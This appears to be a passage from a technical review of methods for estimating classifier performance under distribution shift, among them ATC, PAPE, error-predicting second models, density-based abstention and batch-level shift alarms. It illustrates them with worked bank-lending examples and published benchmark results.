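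ATC uses only the distribution of confidence. If the bank's employed and self-employed applicants had the same distribution of confidence, the estimate would stay the same when the mix changed, even though the true error rose. ATC can also hide differences between classes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) used ATC on artificially shifted photographs to estimate the share of each class's members that a model finds and the share of its predictions for that class that are right. With one cut-off for all classes, the estimates were off by 17 points on average. Using a separate cut-off for each class halved this to 8.5 points.

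Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of shift, even with perfect knowledge of the old distribution and the new inputs. An example shows why. Suppose half of a bank's past applicants defaulted. A warning flag appears in the records of 90% of those who defaulted and 30% of those who repaid, and the classifier predicts default whenever it sees the flag. Its error rate is 20%. Now the share of applicants with a flag rises from 60% to 84%. Two explanations fit:

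| What stayed the same | Share who default now | Error rate now |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of default with and without a flag (covariate shift) | 65% | 23% |
| The chance of a flag among those who default and those who repay (label shift) | 90% | 12% |

The new inputs look the same in both cases, so the estimate depends on which assumption the bank chooses.

Białek and colleagues assume covariate shift. Their method, PAPE, trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, converts its probabilities into weights, and uses those weights to fit a new calibration curve to the old labelled examples. It then averages the recalibrated probabilities over the new inputs to estimate performance. In the bank example, PAPE would replace the stated 98% with 94%, the correct average in the new mix, and estimate a selective risk of 6%. It would not distinguish the two groups, because the curve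 depends only on the original score.

The accuracy estimate is off by no more than the calibration error that remains on the new data. For selective risk, the limit is that error divided by the coverage, provided that the curve doesn't merge scores from both sides of the threshold. At 60% coverage, a remaining error of 1 point could shift the estimated selective risk by 1.7 points.

The researchers tested PAPE on American census data. They trained five kinds of model, including XGBoost and LightGBM, on records from 2015, fitted the estimators on records from 2016, and estimated performance on blocks of 2,000 records from 2017 and 2018. They report that PAPE estimated accuracy, AUC and F1 better than all the earlier methods over 959 combinations of data set and model. Three of the four authors work for NannyML, a company that sells monitoring software, so an independent comparison would be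 more convincing. Sampling noise also limits how small a difference between methods such a test can detect. If the true accuracy is 80%, the observed accuracy in a block of 2,000 records typically differs from it by about 0.7 points.

In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) tested binary classifiers on synthetic data with covariate shift. Plain average confidence beat more complex estimators in many cases, though the best method depended heavily on the case. Three of PAPE's four authors also worked on this study.

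### A separate model that predicts errors

The estimates above describe a whole batch of inputs. To change which individual inputs the system answers, one can train a second model to predict whether the first is wrong.

Kamath and colleagues did this for their question-answering network, which was overconfident on unfamiliar material. They held back 1,600 familiar questions and added 1,600 from another source, such as news articles. They then trained a random forest to predict whether the network's answer was right from seven features: the network's five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. The test mixed familiar questions with questions from a third source that neither model was trained on. The table gives the share of questions that the system could answer at a required accuracy, averaged over 20 pairs of sources.

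| Confidence signal | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own probability | 48% | 21% |
| Random forest, trained on familiar questions only | 54% | 27% |
| Random forest, trained on both kinds | 56% | 29% |
| Perfect ranking | 75% | 67% |

More than two thirds of the gain at 80% accuracy came from the random forest and the rest from the unfamiliar examples. Removing passage length as a feature reduced coverage from 56% to 52%. Passage lengths differ greatly between sources, so the forest could use this feature to detect unfamiliar material and lower its confidence.

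When the test questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar, the random forest hardly improved on the network's own probability, because it had mostly learned to rank one kind of question below the other. The gain also depended on the choice of examples. Trivia questions helped with another question set based on web snippets, but no source helped much with questions that required combining several facts.

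A bank could do the same with a boosted classifier by training the second model on the score and a few columns, using labelled cases from an earlier shift, such as the last recession. In the published test, only the second model used trees, so the test does not show how much a boosted first model would gain. Rabanser and Papernot provide some newer support from neural networks, where only calibrators that used input features as well as the score meaningfully improved the ranking.

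### Selecting by density

Unlike an error predictor, which needs examples of errors, a density score needs only the training inputs. The system abstains where those inputs are sparse. Gustafsson and colleagues tried two such scores on their image data. One fits a Gaussian mixture to the features that a network extracts from the training images and measures the density at the new image. The other measures the distance from the new image to its nearest neighbours in the training set.

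The benchmark included eight data sets with shifts, such as satellite images from countries not in the training data. Abstaining by density worked well compared with the other methods, but on many data sets the prediction intervals for the accepted images still contained the true value less often than the intended 90%.

For boosted trees, a density estimate could flag inputs far outside the training range, such as the applicant who earns two million. Disagreement within an ensemble misses these inputs. The density estimate has to use distances calculated from the original columns, because a distance based on shared leaves would be zero.

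However, density is a poor substitute for the score. If half of the most common type of applicant default, density is high there but the prediction is no better than guessing. Unfamiliar inputs can also be easy. The question-answering network was right on 40% to 48% of the questions from four of the five unfamiliar sources, and abstaining on all of them would have lost those correct answers. A sensible rule could require both a large score and sufficient density, but it needs testing on labelled, shifted data before use.

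### Alarms for a whole batch

A change in coverage can be a sign that the inputs have changed. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) uses unlabelled familiar data to choose several confidence thresholds and calculate a coverage that the system should almost always exceed at each one. It then measures coverage on a window of recent inputs and raises an alarm if coverage repeatedly falls below these levels.

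For example, suppose a system answers 80% of familiar inputs. Coverage would fall to 75% or lower by chance in fewer than one in 200 windows of 500 such inputs. By the earlier rough estimate, the CatBoost weather ensemble's coverage would fall from 80% to about 60% on shifted records, so a window of those records would almost certainly set off the alarm.

In tests with image networks, this alarm was generally more sensitive than earlier methods and much faster, because it compares the window with a few stored numbers instead of the full training set. But in the bank example, it would miss the change if it monitored only the threshold of 0.5, where coverage stays at 60% while selective risk triples. It would also need to monitor a stricter threshold, such as 0.7, where coverage falls from 48% to 40%. Because it is triggered by falling coverage, it could also miss foreign inputs that a boosted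 classifier classifies with high confidence.

Detectron (2023), like the Rejectron algorithm, looks for models that agree with the original on the training data but not on the new inputs. It raises an alarm about the new inputs as a group, rather than abstaining on individual ones, if these models can disagree with the original on clearly more new inputs than familiar ones in a comparable sample. For example, if they can change the labels of 30 out of 100 new applicants but only 8 out of 100 familiar ones, the training data leave the new applicants' labels much less certain.

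This idea suits boosted trees because training includes the new inputs. A tree can then split between 150,000 and two million and give the richer applicant a different label, which the ensembles described earlier could not do. But disagreement does not show that the original prediction is wrong, so the alarm can go off when the model is performing well.

### What data each correction needs

The corrections differ most in the data that an operator has to supply.

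| Correction | Labelled examples | Unlabelled new inputs | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, weighted conformal prediction, EPA | Old distribution | Yes | Old data that cover the new inputs |
| Multicalibration | Old distribution | No | A list of groups or, for MCGrad, columns that reveal them |
| ATC | Old distribution | Yes | A stable link between confidence and error |
| PAPE | Old distribution | Yes | Old data that cover the new inputs |
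| Separate error predictor | Old distribution and an earlier shift | No | An earlier shift similar to the new one |
| Density score | Only to choose the threshold | No | A meaningful distance between inputs |
| Coverage alarm | None | Yes | A shift that lowers confidence |
| Disagreement alarm | Old distribution | Yes | Time to train more models |

Reweighting, multicalibration and PAPE have the strongest evidence when boosted trees are the main model. All three use labels only from the old distribution, so they can't adjust to a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

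Even a few new labels help with this. Suppose the bank obtains the true outcome for 300 recent applicants whom its system answered, and raises an alarm if 12 or more answers were wrong. The bank will raise the alarm about 2% of the time if the selective risk is still 2%, and about 95% of the time if the risk has risen to 6%, whether the rise comes from a new mix of applicants or a new relation between their records and default.

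New labels also improve the model itself. Amoukou and colleagues added trees to existing XGBoost models after shifts between states and years. Where the error had risen by 14 to 24 points, trees fitted to old examples improved performance by 13.9% with EPA weights and by 12.9% with equal weights. With labelled examples from the new distribution, performance improved by 27.4%.
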